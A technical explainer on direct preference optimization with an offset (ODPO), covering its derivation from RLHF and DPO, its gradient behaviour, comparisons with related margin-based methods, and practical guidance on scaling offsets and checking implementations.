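# ODPO: direct preference optimization with an offset for preference strength

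## How direct preference optimization works and what it ignores

Direct preference optimization with an offset (ODPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a judge has preferred one response to the other. It is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method for training on such pairs. Unlike DPO, it accounts for how strongly the judge preferred the winning response. DPO simplifies an older and more laborious procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most of its mathematics comes from RLHF.

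### Preference pairs and RLHF

A preference pair holds two responses to one prompt, x: the winner, y_w, which the judge preferred, and the loser, y_l, also called the dispreferred response. To collect these pairs, developers typically sample two responses from a model and ask a person which is better. They ask for comparisons because absolute scores are hard to give. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* that the quality of a summary, for instance, depends on its coherence, faithfulness and conciseness.

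In RLHF, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task and keep a frozen copy as the reference model, π_ref. They then collect preference pairs and use them to train a second network, the reward model, which assigns a number r(x, y) to any response y to a prompt x. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high reward.

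Training the reward model requires a rule that connects its numbers to people's choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w and r_l are the rewards of the two responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. The probability is 73% when r_w is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on their difference. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l) over the dataset, which makes the choices people made as probable as possible.

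In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model being trained, π_θ, has this objective:

maximize: average reward − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the trained model produces, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty helps because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and because without a penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

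RLHF works, but it takes a lot of compute and tuning. The reward model is usually as large as the language model, reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to their settings, and the language model has to generate new responses throughout training.

### Deriving the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It started from the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective.

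Take a single prompt x. With the KL divergence written out, the objective for a model π is the average, over responses y drawn from π, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimize, the average of

log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) )

This is nearly a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to 1 across all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), fixes that. Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the division only shifts the objective by a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best possible model is

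π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal model is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Suppose only two responses are possible, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The optimal model then gives the better response a probability of 55% with β = 5, 73% with β = 1, and more than 99.99% with β = 0.1.

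Nobody can compute this formula for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues therefore ran it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The troublesome term is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses because they answer the same prompt. It cancels:

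P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log(π_opt(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_opt(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The last step is to put the model in training, π_θ, in place of π_opt and fit it to the recorded choices, just as one would fit a reward model. The quantity β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the estimated reward of a response (Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward). The estimated reward of y_w minus that of y_l is the reward gap, u. The DPO loss for one preference pair is then

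−log σ(u)

and training minimizes its average over the dataset.

At the start of training, π_θ and π_ref are identical, so every estimated reward and every gap is zero, and each pair contributes a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by widening the gaps.

The KL penalty enters DPO through β, which converts changes in log-probability into units of reward, and the training code never computes the penalty itself. At β = 0.5, a reward gap of 1 means that the odds of y_w against y_l have risen about sevenfold relative to the reference model, while at β = 0.1 the same gap means a rise of about 22,000 times. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to its starting point. The rise of 22,000 times is less drastic than it sounds, because small shifts on each of a few hundred tokens multiply together. Lambert adds in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that the dataset and the choice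 of β fix in advance how far DPO will move the model, whereas reinforcement learning applies its penalty to newly generated responses during training.

### What a gradient step does to the two responses

Each gradient step pushes log π_θ(y_w|x) up and log π_θ(y_l|x) down, with a strength of β · σ(−u). The factor σ(−u) is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin, 1/2 at the start of training, and about 0.05 once u reaches 3, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute little. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

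DPO often makes preferred responses less likely. The loss depends only on the gap, which also widens when both probabilities fall and that of y_l falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and produced it in very small experiments with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the effect to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model, and discarding the most similar pairs largely prevented the loss of refusals.

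Meta's developers had the same problem with Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they ran DPO with β = 0.1 and added a second term to the loss, with a weight of 0.2, that directly favors the preferred response. They did this partly to keep that response's probability from falling.

### The missing information: how much better

The DPO loss depends on which of two responses won, but not on by how much. Amini and colleagues give the example of toxicity, where an annotator will strongly prefer a harmless reply to a toxic one. The same annotator may find one of two decent summaries only slightly better. DPO treats the two pairs identically. Both start with a gap of zero and a weight of 1/2, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even for the two summaries. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) make the same point in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct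 Preference Optimization*, writing that the objective "uses the preference direction but not its strength".

The Bradley–Terry model does represent preference strength, since a larger difference in reward means a more lopsided vote. If a hundred people judged each pair, and the harmless reply won 99 votes while the better summary won 55, the best-fitting reward gaps would be about 4.6 and 0.2. The analysis in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) supports this, finding that a DPO step raises a response's probability when the response truly wins more often than the current model implies. But preference datasets often hold a single comparison per prompt, as Khorasani and colleagues note, and one vote can't distinguish a strong preference from a near tie.

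Developers often have information about preference strength but discard it. A toxicity classifier used to label pairs, for example, also scores each response, but a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 is recorded the same way as a pair scored 0.50 and 0.49. Human annotators frequently give graded ratings too. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", and using the magnitude has helped in some cases but has not become standard.

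The best-documented attempt to use it before ODPO was in a reward model. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons and asked annotators to grade each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The developers then subtracted a margin m from the difference in reward, so that the loss for a pair became −log σ(r_w − r_l − m), with a larger m for a stronger preference. A pair with a large margin keeps a high loss until the reward model has separated the two responses by more than that margin. They tried two sets of margins and measured how often the resulting reward model agreed with annotators about helpfulness:

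| Margins, from strongest grade to weakest | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large (3, 2, 1, 0) | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gains are small, averaging half a percentage point and reaching at most 1.6 points, on the clearest pairs. The larger margins made the model slightly worse on pairs that annotators could barely tell apart. Meta's team also noticed that margins pushed the reward scores towards two extremes, which could be a problem for reinforcement learning algorithms that are sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

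The reward model in *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset with AI-generated ratings, used the same kind of loss with a finer measure of preference strength. The margin was the difference between the two responses' scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1, or zero for data with only rankings.

Meta then dropped the margin for Llama 3, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but giving no figures. It still used preference strength to choose which pairs to train on. Annotators graded their preferences on four levels, and Meta kept only the pairs in the top two, for both the reward model and DPO. This filter probably also made a margin less useful, since only two grades of preference were left to distinguish.

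Later work on reward models has not returned to margins either. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses a "scaled" Bradley–Terry loss, which multiplies each pair's loss by its preference strength, because this loss had outperformed both the plain loss and the version with a margin in earlier tests.

All of these results concern reward models, which score text. In DPO the language model itself serves as the reward model, so a margin would directly affect the probabilities of the text it generates. The small gains in the Llama 2 table don't establish how useful that would be. Amini and colleagues at ETH Zürich proposed this change and called it ODPO. It subtracts an offset from the reward gap, and the offset grows with the strength of the preference. Their paper appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024.

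## The ODPO loss and the effect of the offset

The ODPO loss for one preference pair is

−log σ(u − Δ)

where u is the reward gap and Δ is the offset. The offset comes from scores that exist before training, such as human ratings or a classifier's outputs. If the two responses have scores s_w and s_l, the score difference is d = s_w − s_l, and

Δ = α · f(d)

Here f is an increasing function, so stronger preferences get larger offsets, and α scales the offsets. Amini and colleagues mostly used the logarithm for f, with α = 1. When α = 0, the offset is zero and the loss is the DPO loss.

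### The offset as a threshold under noise

Amini and colleagues justify the loss by adding an independent random error to each of the two estimated rewards. The errors come from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve common in models of choice, so their difference follows a logistic distribution. The probability that the noisy reward of y_w exceeds that of y_l is therefore σ(u), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and DPO training raises this probability. ODPO training instead raises the probability that it exceeds it by more than Δ, which is σ(u − Δ). With a reward gap u of 0.8 and an offset Δ of 1.10, for example, y_w comes out ahead 69% of the time, but ahead by more than the offset only 43% of the time.

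Khorasani and colleagues point out that losses of this form use the probability of exceeding a threshold, which is not the probability of the label that an annotator gave. The probabilities of all the labels must add up to 1, but with u = 0 and Δ = 1.10, each response beats the other by more than the offset 25% of the time, and the remaining 50% belongs to no label. A statistical model of graded preferences would need boundaries between the grades, so that "slightly better" meant a noisy gap between, say, 0 and 1. Such a model would penalize a reward gap that was too large for a weak preference, which the ODPO loss never does. Khorasani and colleagues use margins of the same kind in their own method, so this isn't an argument against training with margins. But the theorem only motivates the loss and doesn't make ODPO a maximum-likelihood fit to graded labels.

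### The gradient weight

The derivative of −log σ(u − Δ) with respect to u is −σ(Δ − u). A gradient step on a pair therefore has the same direction as in DPO, but is scaled by β · σ(Δ − u) instead of β · σ(−u).

If β = 0.5 and training has so far raised the log-probability of y_w by 1.0 relative to the reference model and lowered that of y_l by 0.6, the estimated rewards are 0.5 and −0.3, so u = 0.8. DPO gives this pair a loss of 0.37 and a weight of 0.31. If y_w scored 3 points higher than y_l, a logarithmic offset with α = 1 is log 3, or about 1.10. This offset raises the loss to 0.85 and the weight to 0.57, which makes the pair's gradient almost twice as large.

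The same offset has very different effects at other reward gaps:

| Reward gap u | −3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| Weight in ODPO, Δ = 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.020 |

A badly misranked pair already has a weight near 1, so the offset adds almost nothing. The weight is small when the gap is large and positive, but the offset nearly triples it.

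### A soft target

Amini and colleagues describe the loss as enforcing a reward gap of at least Δ. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, make the stronger claim that ODPO provably reaches this gap at the optimum. The theorems don't show this, because they give the probability of exceeding Δ for a given u, not the u that training will reach. The loss has no threshold at u = Δ. The weight there is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, and both keep falling as the gap widens. A pair can end training far above its offset, or below it because other pairs pull the model's parameters in other directions.

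Bolliger and Jäger point out that the offset applies to the reward gap, which already includes β, so the difference in log-ratios is Δ/β. An offset of 1.10 corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 2.2 at β = 0.5 and 11 at β = 0.1. A value of α is therefore hard to interpret without the value of β.

Like the DPO loss, the ODPO loss depends only on the gap and doesn't fix each response's own probability. ODPO is therefore also prone to likelihood displacement, and a large offset may make it worse by continuing to push the gap wider. ODPO also shares an imbalance in DPO's gradients. *AdaDPO* (2026) considers a model that gives y_w a probability of 0.10 and y_l a probability of 0.02, with equal probabilities under the reference model. The DPO gradient with respect to the probabilities themselves, rather than their logarithms, is five times stronger on y_l than on y_w. An offset multiplies both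 gradients by the same factor, so the ratio stays at five.

### Fixed offsets and softmax margin

Other methods subtract an offset that is the same for every pair. SLiC-HF, which Yao Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, has the ranking loss

max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w|x) + log π_θ(y_l|x))

and adds a supervised term to keep the model's text from degenerating. Here δ is a true stopping point: once the log-probabilities differ by more than δ, the ranking loss is zero and the pair stops pushing. ODPO has no such cutoff.

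*SimPO* (2024) is closer in form. It drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, so its loss is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is the fixed offset. If m is the difference between the two averages, the gradient weight is σ(γ − βm), as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) derives, which is the ODPO weight with a constant in place of Δ. *AlphaDPO* (2024) shows that SimPO amounts to DPO with a reference model that gives every token the same probability, plus a constant offset. Under such a reference model the average log-probability per token is identical for all responses, so it cancels.

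A constant offset carries no information about preference strength, so it raises the weights of a near tie and a toxic-versus-harmless pair by the same rule. *AlphaDPO* criticizes SimPO for this "one-size-fits-all approach", but it computes its own offset from the model's probabilities rather than from outside scores.

Varying the offset with the seriousness of the mistake is an older idea, which Gimpel and Smith introduced in 2010 under the name softmax margin. They trained models to choose among possible outputs and added a cost to the score of each wrong output, so that the model had to beat costly mistakes by more. With two responses, the loss is

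−log( exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l + cost)) ) = −log σ(r_w − r_l − cost)

This is the ODPO loss with the cost as the offset. Amini and colleagues note that the two losses coincide only when Δ ≥ 0, because a cost can't be negative. The logarithmic offset doesn't meet this condition when the score difference d is less than 1, because it is then negative. For example, a score difference of 0.5 gives an offset of −0.69, which lowers the pair's starting weight from 0.50 to 0.33.

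### Offsets as a change of reference model

Suppose the offset is simply proportional to the score difference: Δ = α(s_w − s_l). Each score can then join the estimated reward of its own response:

u − Δ = [β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − α s_w] − [β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − α s_l]

Since α s = β log exp(α s/β), each bracket equals

β log( π_θ(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(α s/β)) )

This is an ordinary estimated reward, but its reference model is the original one with the probability of each response multiplied by exp(α s/β). The normalizing constant cancels, as Z(x) does in DPO. DPO with a linear offset is therefore equivalent to ordinary DPO with a reweighted reference model. Training still starts from the original reference model, which gives relatively less probability to high-scoring responses than the reweighted one does. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*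 (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) treats the choice of reference model as one of the design decisions that affect the quality of the trained model.

The reweighted reference model is also the exact RLHF solution for the reward α s, so the offset in effect adds the scores to whatever reward the preferences express. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) use this deliberately to combine objectives. For instance, they train on helpfulness preferences and subtract a margin linear in a reward model's harmlessness scores. They prove that the optimum is the model RLHF would produce for a weighted sum of the two rewards.

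In ODPO the score usually measures the same quality as the preference, so a linear offset counts that quality twice. If people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model with s as the reward, the optimal policy would be proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp((1 + α)s/β), which plain DPO also reaches with β divided by 1 + α. This equivalence requires data in which the lower-scored response sometimes wins, making d negative. It doesn't carry over directly to the experiments in which Amini and colleagues let a classifier pick every winner, because the higher-scored response always wins there and no finite reward gap minimizes the loss.

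A logarithmic offset can't be written as a reweighting. If three responses to one prompt have scores of 3, 2 and 0, the score differences are 1 between the first two, 2 between the last two, and 3 between the first and the last. Any reweighting assigns one number to each response, so the offsets for the two smaller differences would have to add up to the offset for the largest. Logarithmic offsets don't, since log 1 + log 2 is 0.69 and log 3 is 1.10.

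The distinction matters less in practice than this suggests, because the conflict can arise only when the same prompt has several comparisons. With a single pair, some reweighting of the two responses always reproduces the offset, whatever f is. Khorasani and colleagues, who needed the same condition for a different proof, counted how often it fails in real data. Of the 22,756 prompts in their training set from HelpSteer3, 22,112 had only one distinct pair, and 12 had margins that no reweighting could reproduce (excluding comparisons of a response with itself).

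### Objections from later methods

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue that a margin should depend on how the model currently ranks a pair. They say a large margin wastes gradient on pairs the model already ranks correctly, while a small one gives too little gradient to pairs the model ranks wrongly. They list ODPO among the methods susceptible to both problems, because its offset is fixed before training. AMaPO instead adds a margin only to pairs whose gap is below the current batch's average.

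The table of weights above supports part of this. An offset of 1.10 more than doubles the weight of a pair with a gap of 3 but barely changes the weight of a pair with a gap of −3. But ranking pairs correctly is not enough if the aim is to learn preference strength. A gap of 0.8 ranks a pair correctly but is far below the 4.6 that matches a 99-to-1 vote. The extra gradient is wasted only if the offset overstates the real difference in quality.

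Deng and colleagues did not test ODPO, so their experiments don't settle the matter. Their ablation of the zero margin also gave mixed results. They used AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and MT-Bench, which scores conversations of several turns. When they removed the zero margin for well-ranked pairs, the length-controlled win rate of Llama3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 46.1% to 48.6%, but its MT-Bench score fell from 7.2 to 6.7. For the base version of the model, the win rate fell from 26.3% to 22.3%, and the MT-Bench score rose from 6.5 to 6.6.

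*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) reverses ODPO's emphasis. Its method, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the preference pairs, then uses it to reweight the DPO loss for each pair. The policy learns a larger gap when the reward model gives the two responses similar rewards, and a smaller gap when the rewards differ widely. Rho argues that close pairs are the informative ones and that clear pairs lead to overconfidence, because if every annotator prefers the same response, the best-fitting gap is infinite and DPO keeps widening it. A positive offset on clear pairs adds to this widening.

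The case for ODPO here rests on label noise. A single vote favors the worse response almost half the time when the pair is nearly tied, but almost never when one response is clearly better. Amplifying close pairs also amplifies these errors, and Rho acknowledges that strong amplification "risks overfitting to noise". For this reason, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, proposed γ-PO, which, like ODPO, gives larger margins to clear pairs and smaller ones to ambiguous pairs, though it judges clarity by the reward gap of the model being trained.

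Both directions have produced gains. On summaries of Reddit posts, Rho's method beat β-DPO, a variant that adapts β to each batch, by about 5% at standard sampling temperatures. Adding γ-PO to SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.1% to 39.0%. These results come from different models and datasets, so they don't show which emphasis is better. The noise argument suggests that ODPO's emphasis is safer when labels on close pairs are unreliable, and that MADPO's is more attractive when careful annotators have made those labels reliable.

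## Choosing the offset and running the training

The scores used to compute the offset are often easy to get, but scaling them takes more care because the loss depends on the size of each offset, not just on which pairs have larger ones.

### Obtaining scores

The easiest way to get scores is to use a classifier, as Amini and colleagues did for sentiment and toxicity. A classifier can score any number of responses and distinguish small differences between them. But when the same classifier determines both the preferred response and the offset, its mistakes affect both.

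For qualities that no classifier measures well, people can rate each response separately. The summaries in the ODPO experiments came with human ratings on a 7-point scale, so the score difference d runs from 1 to 6 once ties are removed. However, people use such scales inconsistently, and two annotators who agree on which response is better may still give quite different ratings.

Annotators can also grade the preference itself, as they did for Llama 2. This measures the difference directly, but usually on only three or four levels. Khorasani and colleagues checked whether such grades carry information, using HelpSteer3, where annotators grade each preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (strong). They took pairs with at least three judgments, held out one annotator, and kept the case only if the others all chose the same winner. They then checked whether the held-out annotator chose that winner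 too:

| Average strength given by the other annotators | Held-out votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Stronger grades therefore predict more reproducible choices. The test excludes cases where the other annotators were split, so the high percentages don't mean that HelpSteer3 annotators nearly always agree. Perfect agreement on almost 4,000 votes is also suspicious. It would be guaranteed if the dataset's publisher had removed pairs whose grades lay more than two points apart, because any dissenting vote against an average above 1.5 creates a wider gap than that. The test also doesn't measure whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, so it can't be used to decide how to turn grades into offsets.

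Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid scales altogether. They show an annotator two preference pairs and ask which preference is stronger. In training, the model's current reward gap on the weaker pair becomes the offset for the stronger one:

−log σ(u_strong − u_weak)

The gradient does not flow through u_weak, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. These offsets are unbounded and made training unstable, so Chittepu and colleagues clipped them to between 0 and 10 and computed them with a slowly updated copy of the model. The method needs one extra forward pass per training step.

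The experiments compared the new method with DPO using the raw score difference as a margin, which is ODPO without the logarithm. The base model was Llama-3.2-3B, and a reward model judged each result against plain DPO. When the comparisons were derived from the scores in UltraFeedback, the two methods had similar win rates, 62.4% and 61.3%. When GPT-4.1-mini made the comparisons on a sample of 5,000 pairs, the new method won 62.2% of the time and the score-margin method won 56.9%. No human annotators took part in either experiment, so the claim that people find such comparisons easier than ratings still needs testing.

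### Forming the pairs

A developer with an automatic score can build the dataset from prompts alone. Amini and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from the reference model, scored both, and labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They dropped pairs with equal scores. A logarithmic offset requires this step because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Ties usually make up a small share of the data. Khorasani and colleagues removed 2,160 of 38,459 HelpSteer3 comparisons because they were ties.

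The score must be higher for the better response. A toxicity probability is lower for better responses, so the developer must change its sign before subtracting. Otherwise, d is negative for every pair. A logarithm will then fail visibly, but an unscaled difference will run without an error and give the strongest preferences the most negative offsets.

### Choosing the scaling function

With a logarithmic offset and α = 1, the gradient weight at the first training step is σ(log d) = d/(1 + d). In DPO, the weight at that step is 0.50 for every pair.

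| Score difference d | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset, log d | −2.30 | −0.69 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.79 |
| First-step weight with log d | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| First-step weight with unscaled d | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A difference of 1 reproduces DPO. Below 1, the offset is negative, which reduces the margin required between the two responses, and nearly tied pairs have almost no effect early in training. Using the unscaled difference as the offset instead raises the weight of every pair.

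On the 7-point summary ratings, the smallest difference is 1, so no offset is negative, but some can be negative in the sentiment experiment. There, Amini and colleagues set the reward to 1 − p(negative) for reviews classified as negative and 1 + p(positive) for those classified as positive. With two classes, the predicted class has a probability of at least 0.5, so negative reviews score between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment therefore differ by at most 0.5, so their offset is −0.69 or lower and their first-step weight is at most 0.33. Reviews with opposite sentiments differ by between 1 and 2, which gives offsets between 0 and 0.69 and weights between 0.50 and 0.67.

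In the sentiment task, ODPO differed from DPO mainly because it gave little weight to pairs in which both reviews had the same sentiment. ODPO is usually described as requiring a larger gap for strong preferences, but that effect was mild in this task.

The toxicity experiment may have had no positive offsets. Amini and colleagues don't specify whether the reward was a probability or a raw classifier output, but they describe their offsets as based on "Likert scores and classifier probabilities", which suggests a probability. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the logarithm of their difference is never above zero. Even a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 would get an offset of −0.22 and a weight of 0.44, slightly less than in DPO. If the reward was a raw output, differences could exceed 1 and offsets could be positive.

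With the logarithm, the offset depends heavily on the units of the score. Multiplying all scores by 100 adds log 100, or 4.61, to every offset. A pair with d = 0.5 then goes from an offset of −0.69 to 3.91, and its first-step weight rises from 0.33 to 0.98. Changing α can't undo this shift, because α multiplies the offset and the shift is a constant added to it. If the offset used the difference itself instead of its logarithm, dividing α by 100 would undo the change in units. A sensible approach with the logarithm is to choose the score difference that should be treated as in DPO, and to divide all differences by it before taking the logarithm.

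Amini and colleagues compared three offsets on the sentiment task with 5,000 pairs, training each with 14 values of β between 0.1 and 5:

- With log(s_w − s_l), models reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of about 0.4.
- With the unscaled difference s_w − s_l, they reached that reward only at a KL divergence of about 1.
- With log s_w − log s_l, the results lay in between.

All three did better than DPO overall. The third offset's advantage is that the units cancel, but it exaggerates differences between very low rewards. Two clearly negative reviews with rewards of 0.02 and 0.002 would get an offset of 2.30, while two positive reviews would get at most 0.29.

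The comparison favors the logarithm, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the function's shape. With α = 1, the unscaled offsets were all positive and therefore larger, so they pushed the model further. A smaller α might have closed some of the gap, but Amini and colleagues varied α only for the logarithm. They also note that the right scaling can depend on the task. When Khorasani and colleagues ran ODPO on HelpSteer3, they used an unscaled offset of 0.75 times the strength grade.

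### Setting α and β together

Amini and colleagues tested seven values of α from 0 to 1, training on 7,500 sentiment pairs with β = 0.5. Higher values tended to produce higher reward and more KL divergence from the reference model. Among the runs on the Pareto front (those that no other run beat on both measures), the highest rewards came from α = 1 and the lowest divergences from smaller values. The test therefore shows a trade-off rather than a single best α, and it did not include values above 1.

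With a logarithmic offset, α also controls how differently training weights strong and weak pairs. A pair's weight at the first step is d^α/(1 + d^α), so lowering α from 1 to 0.5 raises the weight from 0.09 to 0.24 for d = 0.1 and lowers it from 0.86 to 0.71 for d = 6. In the sentiment task, where most of the effect was on same-sentiment pairs, the higher reward at α = 1 may come as much from ignoring those pairs as from requiring larger gaps on the others.

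Since an offset of Δ asks for a difference in log-ratios of Δ/β, α and β have to be set together. Two real settings differ in this respect by more than a factor of ten:

| | Largest offset Δ | β | Log-ratio difference Δ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Amini and colleagues | 1.79 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| HelpSteer3, Khorasani and colleagues | 2.25 | 0.05 | 45 |

A difference of 3.6 means that the odds of the preferred summary against the other are 36 times those under the reference model. A difference of 45 means a factor of more than 10^19. But spread evenly over two typical HelpSteer3 responses of about 365 tokens each, 45 is about 0.06 per token, which changes each token's probability by roughly 6%. The same settings would require far larger changes per token on one-sentence answers.

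Lowering β with α fixed therefore both loosens the constraint to the reference model and raises the log-ratio difference that each offset requires. The simplest way to separate these effects is to choose β with α = 0 and then vary α at that β. Setting α = 0 gives plain DPO, which is needed as a baseline anyway.

Khorasani and colleagues tuned ODPO on a 1-billion-parameter model with β held at 0.05. They tried offset multipliers of 1/3, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and kept 0.75 because it gave the highest average reward on 500 development prompts. A smaller development set may not show which multiplier is best. When they varied the margin multiplier in one of their own methods, the win rate against DPO was 54.5% at 0.5, 60.3% at 1 and 54.2% at 1.5. With only 224 prompts, each figure had an uncertainty of about six percentage points either way, so the peak at 1 could be due to chance.

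### Running the code

The original implementation is public on GitHub as rycolab's *ODPO* and extends the code released with DPO. Setting `loss=odpo` selects the loss, and `loss.alpha` sets α, which defaults to 1. The repository includes the data for all three tasks and a pipeline for measuring reward and KL divergence. Setting α explicitly is best, since the example command for sentiment uses α = 0.5 and β = 0.7, while the paper's main sentiment runs used α = 1.

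To use ODPO in TRL, a popular library for fine-tuning language models, developers have to change the loss themselves. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation lists more than a dozen loss types, but none with a separate offset for each pair. The change is small and involves storing the offset with each pair, passing it through the data loader, and subtracting it from the reward gap just before the log-sigmoid.

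ODPO adds no measurable computation to training because the offset is a stored number, and Amini and colleagues report identical run times for DPO and ODPO. One run, including evaluation, took about 20 minutes on two RTX 4090 GPUs for sentiment, 2 hours on two 40 GB A100s for toxicity, and 15 hours on two 80 GB A100s for summarization with a 6-billion-parameter model. ODPO does require extra work to obtain the scores if the dataset doesn't already have them.

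### Checking the run

Most implementation errors show up in the loss at the first step, before the model has changed. Since u = 0, the correct loss for a pair is log(1 + exp(Δ)), or log(1 + d) with a logarithmic offset and α = 1. For a pair with d = 3 and β = 0.5, common mistakes give these values:

| Implementation | First-step loss |
|---|---|
| Correct ODPO | 1.39 |
| Offset missing (plain DPO) | 0.69 |
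| Wrong sign, −log σ(u + Δ) | 0.29 |
| Offset added outside the sigmoid, −log σ(u) + Δ | 1.79 |
| Offset multiplied by β | 1.01 |
| Scores 100 times too large | 5.71 |

Putting the offset outside the sigmoid is the easiest mistake to miss. The loss curve shifts, so the offset seems to have an effect, but a constant adds no gradient and the model trains exactly as in DPO. Giving the offset the wrong sign does more harm, because the strongest preferences then get the smallest weights.

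Unit errors can also come from the data. In the HelpSteer3 pipeline of Khorasani and colleagues, the data loader stored preference strength as k/3, while the loss used the original grade k. With a logarithmic offset, using the stored values by mistake would change the offsets from 0, 0.69 and 1.10 to −1.10, −0.41 and 0, so even the strongest preferences would get no more weight than in DPO.

During training, the TRL trainer logs the average reward gap, the share of pairs with a positive gap, and the average log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses. The log-probabilities show likelihood displacement, which can be missed when the gap is growing. According to Hugging Face, DPO typically widens the gap by lowering the log-probabilities of dispreferred responses, so a fall there is normal. A steep fall for preferred responses is a reason to try a smaller offset.

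A more specific check is to measure how well the reward gap correlates with preference strength on held-out pairs. On UltraFeedback, Chittepu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 for plain DPO and 0.34 with the score difference as a margin. When they trained on only 5,000 pairs, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.10, so the margin did not help. Even with exact score differences in the loss, the model learned preference strength only roughly.

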